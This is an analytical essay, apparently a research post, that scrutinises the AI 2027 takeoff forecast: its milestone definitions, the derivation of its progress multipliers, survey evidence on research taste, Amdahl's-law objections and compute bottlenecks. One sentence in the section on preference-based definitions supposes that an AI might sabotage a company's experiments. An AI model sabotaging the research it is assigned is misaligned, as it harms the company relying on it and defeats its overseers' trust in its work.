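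During 2026 the forecasters moved towards defining milestones by what a company would prefer. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a company has an AC once it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. That November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to the SAR in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, defining it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

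This largely avoids the problem of how broad the job is. If the AI can't judge fiction, that weakness matters only as much as the company would miss the skill. Researchers also wouldn't have to measure a percentile. They could ask managers, who would have direct experience of the AI, which workforce they would choose.

They would have much less experience of the alternative. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, worked at METR when he interviewed Lifland. He said METR was struggling to measure how much AI speeds up programmers, because nobody wanted to work without it. A company also wouldn't reveal its preference by firing people. Lifland pointed out that humans remain useful after the AC milestone. The same is probably true at the SAR threshold, where the sensible choice would be to keep both workforces.

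The preference also depends on more than research ability. A company that suspected its AI of sabotaging experiments might choose the humans even if the AI had better taste. A company might also prefer an AI with worse taste. Suppose an AI workforce has half the taste of the world's best researchers but gets three times as many useful experiments out of the same chips, because it catches bugs early and stops hopeless runs. It would make 1.5 times as much progress, so the company would prefer it. This workforce would be a SAR by the November 2026 description but not by the December 2025 definition. Lifland and colleagues still forecast the SAR partly by extrapolating research taste, so the difference between the two could affect their dates.

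The change in definition also complicates comparisons with the original forecast. In November 2026 all the forecasters expected a SAR at some point in 2027, and the takeoff forecast's median was July 2027. But the takeoff forecast required a SAR to be 30 times as numerous as the company's researchers and 30 times as fast as the best of them, and the later definition doesn't. An AI could therefore meet the new definition on the original schedule and still fall well short of the workforce Kokotajlo and Lifland had in mind.

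## How the forecast reaches multipliers of 5, 25, 250 and 2,000

The takeoff forecast uses a progress multiplier for each milestone. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 by listing the ways such a coder would help a company. They based the superhuman AI researcher's multiplier of 25 mainly on surveys, then multiplied it by gains in research taste to get 250 and 2,000 for the last two milestones. An error in the 25 therefore carries over to both later multipliers, while an error in the 5 affects only the first gap between milestones.

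### A multiplier of 5 for the superhuman coder

Since a company with a superhuman coder (SC) mostly waits for its experiments, Kokotajlo and Lifland listed ways in which cheap coding could get more out of the same chips, and guessed how much each would speed up research:

| Effect of the SC | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| The company can concentrate its chips on the most valuable project | 1.5 to 3 |
| Teams run smaller experiments where they can | 1.2 to 2 |
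| Less waste, through fewer bugs, constant monitoring and earlier stopping | 1.2 to 2 |
| Fancier experiments, which test more variables at once | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Copies of one AI share the same blind spots | 0.8 to 1 |

The logarithmic midpoints of these ranges multiply to 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 5. The calculation left out any help the superhuman coder would give with choosing experiments, which would raise the number. But the same approach gave an implausibly high figure for the superhuman researcher, which suggested that the coder's number should be lower.

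The first factor is the largest. Today, giving a company's best team all of its chips instead of a fifth of them might make that team only 1.5 times faster, because the chips would sit idle while the team wrote code. With an SC, the next experiment would be ready almost at once, so the team could go about five times faster with all the chips.

This only helps if the best team's project is worth more than the ones that stop. Running one of five equally valuable projects at five times the speed adds nothing to the total. A gain of 1.5 to 3 therefore assumes that the best project is worth 1.5 to 3 times as much as an average one, and that someone can tell which it is. At this stage that person is a human manager, so even the SC's multiplier depends on human research taste. Without the gain of 1.5 to 3, the product would be 2.8.

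The formula for calendar time gives a gap of 0.40 years between the SC and the superhuman researcher at a starting multiplier of 5. The gap would be 0.51 years at a multiplier of 3.4 and 0.26 years at 10.

### A multiplier of 25 for the superhuman AI researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the multiplier for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in three ways and got 417, 26 and 24. They set 417 aside because it felt too high, and chose 25.

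The 417 comes from extending the SC's list. The calculation multiplies the SC's 5 by three factors of 1.5 to 3, one for moving chips between projects, one for fixing flawed designs and stopping experiments early, and one for running smaller experiments. It also multiplies by 1.1 to 1.5 for fancier experiments. Two more factors cover research taste, with 2 to 8 for the number of researchers thinking about each choice and 1.5 to 5 for the quality of their judgement. A factor of 0.3 to 1 allows for shared blind spots. The 90% interval runs from 130 to 1,900.

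Together, the two taste factors multiply the estimate by about 11. Without them it would still be about 38, so taste isn't the only reason it is so high. Overlap between the factors probably also raises it. For example, if an AI has the judgement to skip a pointless experiment, the company can't also save compute by running that experiment at a smaller scale.

Overlap could also inflate the SC's multiplier, which comes from the same kind of list and isn't backed by a survey. Suppose overlap reduces the logarithm of every factor by the same proportion, enough to bring 417 down to 25. The SC's 5.8 would then become about 2.6, and the gap between the SC and the SAR would last about seven months instead of five.

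The estimate of 26 starts with an imagined company whose staff all work 30 times faster on the same chips. For each day of work a researcher experiences, the company has only a thirtieth of the usual compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore needed to know how much research slows down when compute is scarce, and their evidence was two informal polls.

In a Twitter poll, 185 people estimated how much faster their research would go with ten times the compute. About 26% expected to be less than 20% faster and 37% expected to be more than twice as fast, so the median was between 1.2 and 2 times. Six AI safety researchers answered the same question on Slack, with a median of 1.18. Only the Slack group also answered the more relevant question of how fast they would go with a tenth of the compute. Their median was 60% of their current speed, with answers from 20% to 100%. These six answers seem to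 have come from five people, because one gave separate figures for theoretical work (no slowdown) and experimental work (half speed).

Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that researchers at frontier companies depend more on compute than either group, so they lowered the 60% to 40%. If every tenfold cut leaves 40% of the speed, a thirtyfold cut leaves

0.4^(log 30 ÷ log 10) = 0.4^1.48 ≈ 0.26.

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast gives this formula but states the result as 0.22. Thirty times 0.22 is 6.6, which the forecast rounds to 7, while the correct figure gives 7.7. The error may have moved the estimate in the right direction, because further cuts may hurt more than the formula assumes. The Slack group expected to lose much more from a tenfold cut than to gain from a tenfold increase.

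The result depends more on the guess of 40% than on the arithmetic. Using the Slack group's 60% would raise the multiplier from 7 to 14. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team who thought the project might go five times faster with ten times the compute. If the same ratio holds when compute is cut, a tenth of the compute would leave 20% of the speed, and thinking 30 times faster would make research only 2.8 times faster.

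Three more steps turn this company into one with SARs:

- It gets 30 times as many researchers, which Kokotajlo and Lifland think would triple its speed (1.5 to 6 times). They reached this number by brainstorming what the extra workers could do, such as watching experiments as they run, thinking harder about each design, and pursuing theory that needs little compute.
- Everyone becomes as good as the best researcher, for a factor of 2.5 (1.25 to 5). In Kokotajlo and Lifland's own small survey, the median answer was that a company made up of people as good as its best would progress 6.25 times as fast as one made up of median people. A real company already has its best people, so they counted half of this gain on a logarithmic scale, and the square root of 6.25 is 2.5.
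- The researchers become copies of each other and lose the variety of a human staff, which multiplies progress by 0.25 to 0.95. Kokotajlo and Lifland call this a wild guess.

The product is 7 × 3 × 2.5 × 0.49 ≈ 26, where 0.49 is the middle of the diversity range on a logarithmic scale. The 90% interval is 8 to 139.

The estimate of 24 uses interviews from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). In March 2024, the interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies of each colleague were working at 30 times human speed, while compute kept growing as usual. The five estimated how long various amounts of normal AI progress would take under those conditions. The table shows each person's answer for the shortest period they discussed, along with how much they thought better-designed experiments would speed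 up the experimental part of a project.

| Researcher | Progress in the scenario | Speed-up | Gain from better-designed experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years' worth in 2 years | 1.5 | 15% |
| 2 | 5 years' worth in 18 months | 3.3 | Some, but less than from fixing all bugs |
| 3 | 60 years' worth in 3 years | 20 | 2 to 4 times |
| 4 | 3 years' worth in 0.3 years | 10 | 2 to 5 times |
| 5 | 3 years' worth in 1 year | 3 | 10% to 15% |

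The geometric mean of the speed-ups is 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled it because the question was about all AI progress, and only about half of that comes from algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its normal pace, the exact conversion is 2 × 5 − 1 = 9, which would lower the final estimate by a tenth. They then multiplied by 2.5 because copies of ordinary employees aren't all as good as the best one. This gives 25, or 24 in their simulation, with a 90% interval of 5 to 112.

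Forethought's interviewers found the five researchers through their own professional networks, and think the group best represents researchers who expect fairly fast progress. With so few people, one answer makes a large difference to the mean. The median speed-up is 3.3, well below the mean of 5, because Researcher 3 expected a much larger speed-up than most of the others.

The interviews also provide a small test of whether multiplying a list of factors exaggerates the total. Researcher 3's figures for fewer bugs, better designs, smaller experiments and better priorities multiply to at least 400, but the direct answer was 20. Kokotajlo and Lifland say the product is typically higher than the direct answer. But Researcher 5's four factors multiply to only about 1.5, half the direct answer, so multiplying factors doesn't always exaggerate.

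### Whether the two estimates agree

Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that 26 and 24 were so close, and gave this as a reason for choosing 25. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both estimates include the same 2.5 from the same survey, so a mistake in that figure would move both in the same proportion.

The remaining parts of the two estimates differ more than the totals do. Before the adjustments for competence and diversity, both estimates describe nearly the same company, with 30 times as many people working 30 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland's steps put the company's multiplier at 7 × 3 = 21, while the lab employees' answers imply 5 × 2 = 10. The totals match only because Kokotajlo and Lifland apply the discount for lost diversity only to the 21. The discount should apply to the lab employees' answers too, because they were imagining copies of a varied human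 staff and so had no reason to allow for this loss.

The next table shows how much this and other changes would matter. Each row makes one change to the published estimates.

| Change | Estimate based on the compute polls | Estimate based on the lab employees |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 24 |
| Correct 0.22 to 0.26 | 29 | 24 |
| Use the Slack group's 60% instead of 40% | 52 | 24 |
| Use the Gemini researcher's ratio | 10 | 24 |
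| Raise the 7 to 10 because AIs don't sleep | 37 | 24 |
| Apply the diversity discount to both | 26 | 12 |
| Use the median lab employee instead of the mean | 26 | 16 |
| Halve the competence factor to 1.25 | 13 | 12 |

Lifland favoured the adjustment for sleep, but Kokotajlo preferred to keep the 7. He thought working around the clock is worth less than thinking faster, and he didn't want to extrapolate from the poll results beyond a thirtyfold cut.

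Correcting the arithmetic and applying the diversity discount to both gives 29 and 12, with a middle value of about 19. Lowering the SAR's multiplier from 25 to 19, and the later multipliers in proportion, would add a little over two months to the three gaps combined, a modest change for a one-year forecast. The dates could move considerably more depending on how much frontier research depends on compute, which is uncertain.

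*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, reaches a similar number by a separate argument. It compares an ordinary AI company with a much weaker one that has the same total compute. The ordinary company has 4,000 researchers and a year to work, while the weaker one has a week and 800 researchers, none better than the median. Greenblatt, who wrote most of the post, guesses that the ordinary company would need at most a tenth of its year to match the weaker one's progress. An automated company with 200,000 excellent researchers and the equivalent of 50 years should then be at least ten times faster than the ordinary one, and Greenblatt's best guess is about 20 times.

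The comparison assumes that adding better labour helps about as much as removing it hurts. Greenblatt gives several reasons why it might not. For example, a few very good researchers may matter a great deal to a company that has none, while a company that already has some gains less from making everyone equally good. The imagined AIs are also faster than a SAR has to be, and Greenblatt assumes they don't suffer from a lack of diversity. The argument therefore supports a number somewhat below 20 on the takeoff forecast's terms.

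### How much of the 25 comes from taste

Research taste has its own factors only in the estimate that Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected. In the other two, it is mostly included in the factor of 2.5 for general competence. The same survey gave a ratio of 3.25 for taste alone. Taking the square root, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did for general competence, gives 1.8 for taste and leaves a factor of about 1.4 for engineering and everything else. If the SARs had no better taste than the company's present staff, these two estimates would fall from 26 and 24 to about 14 and 13.

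The factor of 3 for extra researchers also includes some research taste, since part of their work is choosing experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland don't say how much of the 3 they attribute to taste.

The lab employees' views on better-designed experiments are relevant to the same question, because the AI copies they imagined had more time to think but no more skill than the people they replaced. Two of the five employees expected a gain of 15% or less. One interviewee told Forethought that many people already select experiments very well, and that noise in the results limits how good anyone can get. Another suspected that the value of experiments follows a power law, so the copies might find more of the rare, very valuable ones. The normal and Pareto versions of Lifland's sampling model differ in the same way, and five interviews are too few to settle which is right.

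Better judgement therefore less than doubles the SAR's multiplier. Most of the 25 comes from having more researchers and from their working faster.

### Multipliers of 250 and 2,000

From the SAR to the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), the forecast relies on taste alone. Both milestones require the same advantage in speed and number, so only skill differs. Kokotajlo and Lifland count only the part of skill that is research taste, because they expect engineering to matter little once experiments are the bottleneck. The SIAR is two median-to-best gaps above the best researcher, so they square the survey's ratio:

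25 × 3.25² ≈ 264,

which they round to 250. They don't take a square root this time, since every SAR is already as good as the best human. Had they used the ratio for overall competence, the result would have been 25 × 6.25² ≈ 980.

Kokotajlo and Lifland define the SIAR by the value of its labour and explicitly exclude compute bottlenecks. The survey answers, however, include those bottlenecks, because they are about how much faster a whole company would progress with a fixed amount of compute.

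This makes no difference if each further gap in skill speeds up research by the same factor of 3.25, because two gaps then give 3.25², however large each gap is in terms of labour. But the factor will shrink if compute limits a superhuman researcher more than a human one. If each gap above the best human were worth only √3.25 ≈ 1.8, the SIAR's multiplier would be about 81, and the time from the SAR to artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be nearly six months longer.

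For the ASI, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how many more SAR-to-SIAR jumps the AI has to make. In the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Lifland estimated 0.75 of a jump for applying the standard to the whole field instead of one company, and 0.5 for covering every cognitive task. Each jump is a factor of about 10, so 1.25 jumps give 10^1.25 ≈ 18. They reduce this to 8 because they expect returns to research effort to fall, and multiplying the SIAR's 250 by 8 gives 2,000.

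This reduction seems to be a mistake. If returns fall, researchers need longer to build an ASI, but the finished ASI is no worse at research. Kokotajlo and Lifland already allow for the longer time by raising the 1.25 jumps to 1.5 when they estimate the human-only time. On the other hand, the half jump for other cognitive tasks may not improve AI research at all, since learning to write better novels doesn't necessarily help an AI choose better experiments. Without the half jump, the factor would be 5.6.

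None of this affects the dates much, because the multiplier at the end of a gap matters less than the one at the start. With a factor of 18 the last gap would be about two weeks shorter, and with 5.6 it would be about a week longer.

If the multiplier stayed at 25, the work from the SAR to ASI would take about 4.6 calendar years instead of less than six months.

### Amdahl's law and what the reply asks of taste

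In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), the blogger Steve Newman doubts that a process as varied as AI research can speed up this much. By Amdahl's law, if a share s of the work gets no faster, the whole can speed up by a factor of at most 1/s. A multiplier of 25 therefore requires that at most 4% of the work stay at human speed. At 250 the limit is 0.4%, and at 2,000 it is 0.05%.

Newman was not persuaded by Kokotajlo and Lifland's reply that better-chosen experiments can make up for slow steps. In Newman's view, this works only if progress is the speed of experiments multiplied by the quality of their selection, and good experiments don't make up for slowness in a company's other work, such as preparing data and managing training runs. Newman also expected the ability to choose experiments to arrive well after the ability to carry them out.

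Greenblatt pointed out in the comments that the definition of a SAR rules out much of this. In Newman's example, AI is vastly better than people at most of 200 research activities but gives little help with ten of them. If those ten make up 1% of the work, research can't go more than 100 times as fast. But a SAR matches the best people at the whole job and is 30 times faster, so it would do those ten activities 30 times faster too. Newman accepted that the objection had mostly rested on a narrower reading of the milestones. An AI this broad is harder to build, so Newman came to doubt the human-only times instead.

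An AI can't make an experiment run faster just by thinking faster. Suppose running experiments on the chips takes a third of each research cycle, and AI cuts the rest to nothing. The company then completes three times as many cycles. A multiplier of 25 would require each cycle to produce about 8 times as much progress as before, a multiplier of 250 about 83 times, and a multiplier of 2,000 about 670 times. Smaller experiments and fewer bugs can supply some of this increase, but in the forecast all gains beyond the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) have to come from taste.

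The reply works at these levels only if the better experiments don't take correspondingly longer to run and the AI can find them. An experiment that yields ten times as much information but occupies the chips ten times as long is no more efficient. In the Pareto version of Lifland's sampling model, the SIAR would have to compare about 110 times as many options as the best human to reach its advantage of 10.6. In the lognormal version, a team that already compares 1,000 options would have to compare tens of millions.

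Taste would also have to help with whatever else holds research back. Lifland told Newman that taste multiplies progress and isn't tied to many separate activities, and asked for examples of activities where AI abilities might differ widely. Collecting data from people may be an exception. Unless synthetic data can replace human experts, a company that chooses its experiments very well could still have to wait for them to write examples or grade answers.

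Greenblatt considered compute the more important question, and thought that much better taste together with perfect implementation could make experiments more than 100 times as useful. This estimate relied on a guess that the best employee at an AI company uses compute ten times as well as the median one, about three times the ratio in Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey. Greenblatt still thought the forecast's multipliers were too high and its human-only times somewhat too long. These errors partly offset each other, but overall Greenblatt expected a somewhat slower takeoff than the forecast does.

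Economists have a standard way to express the compute limit, which *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses. Research output depends on labour L and compute C, both set to 1 at the start:

output = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The parameter ρ describes how easily labour and compute can replace each other. If ρ is −0.2 and compute stays fixed, even unlimited labour multiplies output by only (½)^(−5) = 32. That limit would allow a SAR's multiplier of 25 but not a SIAR's 250. The essay argues that labour can replace compute more easily in AI research than in the industries on which such estimates of ρ are based, which would raise the limit.

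If a researcher with better taste is worth more workers, taste increases L in the formula and the limit of 32 still applies. Kokotajlo and Lifland instead assume that better taste gets more progress out of every experiment, which multiplies the formula's whole output and has no such limit. Their multipliers of 250 and 2,000 depend on this assumption, unless labour can replace compute much more easily than a ρ of −0.2 implies.

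## Evidence for large differences in taste, among humans and beyond them

Kokotajlo and Lifland rely on two beliefs about research taste to get from a multiplier of 25 to one of 2,000. They think human AI researchers differ greatly in taste, even within a leading company, and that an AI at the limits of intelligence could have at least 1,000 times the taste of the best humans. They support the first belief with a small survey, conversations with researchers, and the pay of top researchers. They offer an argument for the second but no measurements.

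### The survey of eight researchers

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends who were current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked each friend how much faster research at their company would go if everyone were as good as its best person rather than its median person. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed a factor of 4 before they saw the answers. The median answer was 6.25, and the median for research taste alone was 3.25. Dividing 6.25 by 3.25 leaves a factor of about 1.9 for engineering and everything else, so the friends seem to have thought taste accounted for more of the difference.

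Eight answers are too few to justify the decimals. The median of eight ranked answers is the midpoint of the fourth and fifth, so 3.25 could come from one person who said 3 and another who said 3.5. Kokotajlo and Lifland report only the medians, which don't show how much the friends disagreed. The five lab employees Forethought interviewed about AI speed-ups gave answers from 1.5 to 20. If the eight friends' answers about taste varied as much, the 95% interval around 3.25 would be roughly 1.3 to 8 from sampling error alone. Because the forecast squares this ratio, the superintelligent AI researcher's multiplier could then range from about 44 to 1,600, instead of 250.

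A larger sample would narrow that interval, but the result would still be biased if people who know the forecasters tend to share their views. The friends' median was well above the forecasters' guess, so they didn't simply repeat it. Lifland's later estimates for taste, 3.7 and then 4, have stayed close to the survey's.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody has seen either imagined company. The friends knew what it was like to work with one excellent researcher and had to guess what a whole company of them would achieve. A company of median researchers would also lack the few people who set its direction, so it might be slow even if most of its staff chose experiments reasonably well. That would make the ratio larger than the difference in individual taste. In a company of the best researchers, several people might pursue the same good idea, which would make the ratio smaller.

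The friends may also have given star researchers too much credit. Suppose a researcher finds an improvement in March that a colleague would have found in June. The company gains three months' use of it, but the researcher gets credit for the whole improvement. Someone who is regularly a few weeks ahead can collect most of the famous results, even if the company would be only slightly slower without them. The excess credit is largest when many people are working on the same problem, and small when nobody else would have had the idea for years.

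### What pay shows

Kokotajlo and Lifland also point out that AI companies pay their top researchers very highly and that this pay has been growing quickly. They infer from salaries that the best researcher is much further above the median than the median is above the worst.

Pay is in one respect better evidence than answers to a hypothetical question, because employers are spending their own money. But it is hard to convert pay into a ratio of taste. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on compute for research. A researcher who makes that compute 1% more productive is worth $100 million a year. A researcher's pay could therefore be enormous even if their taste is only slightly better, as long as their decisions affect how the company uses most of its chips.

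Companies also pay for things other than taste, such as knowledge of a rival's methods or the colleagues a researcher might bring along. And they have to judge researchers largely by their track records, which partly reflect luck.

### Skill and luck in careers

No study has separated skill from luck among the staff of AI companies, but there is research on scientists and other creative workers. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016) introduced a model in which a paper's impact is the product of two numbers:

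impact = Q × p.

Each scientist has a Q that stays the same throughout their career, while p is luck, drawn afresh for each paper. A scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be any of their papers, early or late, yet some scientists consistently have more impact than others, and the model fits both facts.

Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, used this model to compare 28 fields in film, music, books and science. Their data included 1.2 million scientists and about 87 million papers, and they measured a paper's impact by its citations over ten years. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so luck's share of the variation is

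R = variance of log p ÷ (variance of log Q + variance of log p).

R was above one half in every field. It was 0.517 in theoretical computer science and 0.523 in engineering, which were among the sciences least affected by luck.

These figures weaken the survey less than they may seem to, because luck averages out over many papers. If luck is independent from one paper to the next, as the model assumes, an R of 0.517 means that Q explains about 48% of the variation in single papers but about 90% in ten-paper averages. So people who had watched a colleague through ten projects would have a fairly good idea of that colleague's Q.

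But Q includes everything that persists through a career, not just skill. Janosov and colleagues calculated Q for film directors, measuring a film's impact by how many people rated it on IMDb. Christopher Nolan had the highest Q, at 1,719, while Michael Curtiz, who directed *Casablanca*, had a Q of 4.8. Curtiz died in 1962, decades before anyone could rate a film online, so much of this nearly 360-fold difference presumably reflects when the two directors worked. A scientist's Q could similarly reflect the advantages of a famous university or well-connected co-authors.

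*Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (2020) goes further in criticizing the model, disputing that Q measures talent. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) offers an explanation that doesn't rely on talent. It starts from a model in which scientists cite a few papers at random and copy some of those papers' references. (Studies of misprints that spread from one reference list to another suggest that scientists copy about 80% of their citations.) The simple version of this model can't explain why some scientists are consistently highly cited, but an upgraded version could.

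Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, tried to separate a lasting personal factor from momentum, where one success temporarily helps the next. They studied people who publish open-source software packages, and measured success by how many other packages came to depend on theirs. For each distance k, they calculated the correlation r(k) between works k positions apart in the same person's career, and fitted the curve

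r(k) = A + Bρ^k, with ρ below 1.

The constant A captures any lasting personal factor, which makes even distant works similar, while the second term captures momentum, which fades as the works get further apart. In Ibrahim and Zaki's main analysis, the lasting factor accounted for only about a fifth of the persistence in people's success. This may be an underestimate, because most works never gained any dependents and Ibrahim and Zaki kept those zeros in the data.

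Ibrahim and Zaki also do not call the lasting factor "ability", because it includes a person's visibility and position. They cite a study of research funding in which people who narrowly won a grant later received more than twice as much funding as people who narrowly lost. Something similar could happen in an AI company if a researcher with an early success gets more chips and stronger colleagues. The eight friends would have had to allow for that when judging how good their best colleague was.

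The level of a person's work can change. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) models careers in which someone's typical impact rises for a period. The person who looks best at a company in a given year may be on a hot streak.

These studies make it likely that researchers differ in lasting ways, but they can't confirm the figure of 3.25. R is a share of the variation, so it could be the same whether the best researcher is 2 or 200 times as good as the median. Citations and package dependents also don't measure progress per unit of compute. Luck, momentum and misplaced credit are reasons to suspect that 3.25 is too high. But Greenblatt guessed that the best employee uses compute about 10 times better, so informed people disagree about whether 3.25 is too high or too low.

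### Davidson and Houlden's use of the survey

To develop Forethought's model of a software intelligence explosion, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden needed to know how much research speeds up when AI researchers get smarter. Their median assumptions implied that ten times as much effective training compute makes research about 4 times faster. In the comments on Forethought's post about the model, Davidson checked this figure against the survey of eight by combining the survey's ratio with Greenblatt's estimate of how much effective compute separates a worse human expert from a better one.

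Davidson first estimated a 1.5-fold speedup for each tenfold increase in effective compute. A commenter noticed that the spreadsheet used 2.5, a figure Kokotajlo and Lifland had derived from the survey, instead of the survey's own 6.25. Davidson agreed and raised the estimate to 2.2. Both estimates are consistent with a gap of about 200-fold in effective compute between the median and the best researcher, or 2.3 tenfold steps, since 2.5^(1/2.3) ≈ 1.5 and 6.25^(1/2.3) ≈ 2.2.

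The right number depends on the comparison. The 6.25 is for comparing two companies, each staffed by people of equal ability. Davidson needed this comparison because a company that improves its AI improves every copy at once. Kokotajlo and Lifland used the 2.5 to compare a company of the best people with a real one.

However, the 2.5 comes from assuming that a real company is halfway between the two imagined ones on a logarithmic scale, not directly from a survey answer. If a company's speed depended on its staff's average ability, a real company would be much closer to the all-median one. Among 1,700 researchers with lognormally distributed ability, the average is only about 1.16 times the median, so replacing everyone with the best would speed up research about 5.4 times. If a few excellent people already make nearly all the important decisions, the speedup would be well below 2.5 times.

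Even the corrected 2.2 is far below the 4 implied by the model. Davidson said this might mean the model gave too much weight to smarter AI. But together with the model's other assumptions, the lower figure implied that a company would gain more from running twice as many copies of its AI than from doubling the effective compute used to train it, which seemed wrong to Davidson. Greenblatt's estimate also assumes that some of the extra compute goes into more copies and faster thinking, so the effect of ability alone could be larger than 2.2. The commenter thought 4 was still within the range of reasonable uncertainty.

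### No visible ceiling among humans

In the AI 2027 scenario, the progress multiplier keeps rising after superintelligence and reaches 1,000,000 by 2035. Kokotajlo and Lifland defend such high numbers by asking where the ceiling on research taste might be.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the best researcher at a leading company has about three times the taste of the median researcher there. They guess that this median researcher has at least three times, and possibly ten times, the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide. Most people couldn't do AI research at all. Kokotajlo and Lifland conclude that taste has a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few people are far above the rest, and that taste doesn't seem to level off at the top.

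A ratio between the median and the best can't show whether taste levels off near the top. Comparing the best researcher with the tenth best would be more informative, as Davidson suggested in the comments on Forethought's post. If taste among 1,700 researchers is lognormal, the best should have about 1.3 times the taste of the tenth best. Under a power law, which has a heavier tail, the ratio would be about 1.5. If the top researchers were all close to a ceiling, it would be close to 1. Eight people's guesses wouldn't be enough to distinguish these cases reliably. Davidson guessed that the speed-up from the tenth best to the best might be as large as the one from the median to the best, which would mean a much steeper rise than either distribution gives.

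Even a very wide spread among humans is weak evidence about where the problem itself sets a ceiling. Suppose people have to find a number between 1 and 1,000 by asking yes-or-no questions. Someone who tries the numbers in order needs about 500 questions on average, while someone who halves the range each time needs about 10. The second person is 50 times as good, but no intelligence could noticeably improve on 10, because an answer can't be relied on to rule out more than half of the remaining numbers. Someone who saw only the scores might think that much better ones were possible.

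Other problems leave a lot of room above the best humans. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the example of chess, where Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years and still not match the best computer programs. But a chess program can calculate the consequences of a move from the rules, whereas an AI researcher often has to run an experiment to find out what happens. It is an open question whether AI research is more like chess or more like the guessing game, and we can't answer it from the spread of human ability.

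### Lindy's law and a thousand Earths

To estimate how far the ceiling might be above the best human, Kokotajlo and Lifland use an analogy with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things will probably last about as long again as they already have. A pile of leaves that has been on a lawn for days will probably last days more, and the Great Pyramid, which has stood for millennia, will probably stand for millennia more. By analogy, they suggest that the limit for humans could be about as far above the top geniuses as those geniuses are above their more normal peers.

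Lindy's law has some justification for lifetimes, because something encountered at a random moment in its existence has an even chance of having more than half its life left. This reasoning doesn't apply to research taste, because the best living researcher isn't a random point between no taste and the maximum. The result also depends on the scale. If the median is 1 and the best is 3.25, going the same distance again gives 5.5 on a linear scale and 10.6 on a logarithmic one. The weaker claim, that the best person alive probably isn't exactly at the limit, is much easier to accept, and it is the only part that Kokotajlo and Lifland say they are confident about.

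Kokotajlo and Lifland then imagine a much larger human population, such as 1,000 or a million Earths. They think its best researcher would have perhaps 10 times the taste of today's best, roughly the level of a superintelligent AI researcher. They don't explain the factor of 10, but it can be checked, because the shape of the distribution determines how much better the best person in a larger population is expected to be.

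The table shows how much better the best person would be than today's best researcher. The company rows assume 1,700 researchers, a best-to-median ratio of 3.25, and a similar company on every Earth. The worldwide rows assume 100,000 AI researchers per Earth, the best of whom has about 10 to 33 times the taste of the worldwide median. That range follows from Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess that a leading company's median researcher is 3 to 10 times as good as the median worldwide.

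| Population and distribution | 1,000 Earths | 1,000,000 Earths |
|---|---|---|
| One company, lognormal | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| One company, power law | 3.3 | 11 |
| AI researchers worldwide, lognormal | 2.0 to 2.9 | 3.5 to 6.8 |
| AI researchers worldwide, power law | 4.3 to 9.2 | 18 to 85 |

Even in the most favourable case, 1,000 Earths would give slightly less than a factor of 10. A million Earths would be enough under a power law, but the takeoff forecast assumes a lognormal distribution when it calculates human-only times. With a lognormal distribution in one company, reaching 10.6 times the best researcher's taste would take more than 10²⁰ Earths.

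The human distribution, as the forecast describes it, therefore gives little support to the idea that a superintelligent AI researcher would be only somewhat further along that distribution than the best person alive. This doesn't rule out such taste, since an AI company wouldn't be looking for a talented human.

### Minds that aren't human

The last step of the argument therefore has to account for most of the thousandfold headroom. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that humans occupy a tiny region in the space of possible minds. AI designers can change the size of the "brain", its architecture and how it learns, and human brains have known inefficiencies. So they expect a further gap between a superintelligent AI researcher and the best that is eventually possible. They admit that the size of this gap is hard to reason about, and compare themselves to a caveman who wades into the ocean and wonders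 how deep it gets miles from shore.

A commenter on Forethought's post gave a more concrete reason to expect large gains. Someone who had read and understood the entire internet would approach research from a different direction than anyone before, and might easily find ideas that are nearly impossible for other people to find. Each new AI that became the most intelligent being in the world could likewise find new ideas that were easy for it. Davidson thought this was an interesting reason for returns to intelligence to be higher above the human range than within it.

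But how much a better mind helps depends on the problem. Good taste saves compute when a researcher can foresee a result or think of a more informative test. Some results are unpredictable for any mind, such as which of two nearly identical training runs will do better when the difference is due to chance. Suppose the best human researchers use 1% of their compute on experiments whose results nobody could predict, and the same progress requires those experiments. By Amdahl's law, perfect taste would then yield at most 100 times as much progress from the same compute, well short of 1,000. This limit isn't strict, because a better researcher might find a route that avoids these experiments, but the argument from the space of minds doesn't address it.

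The survey measured one gap, a factor of 3.25 between the median and the best human. An AI 1,000 times as good as the best human would be almost six such gaps ahead (3.25^5.9 ≈ 1,000), but nothing in the survey shows that even a second gap would bring the same improvement as the first. There are no researchers outside the human range to define a gap, so expressing the AI's advantage as six gaps only restates the thousandfold figure.

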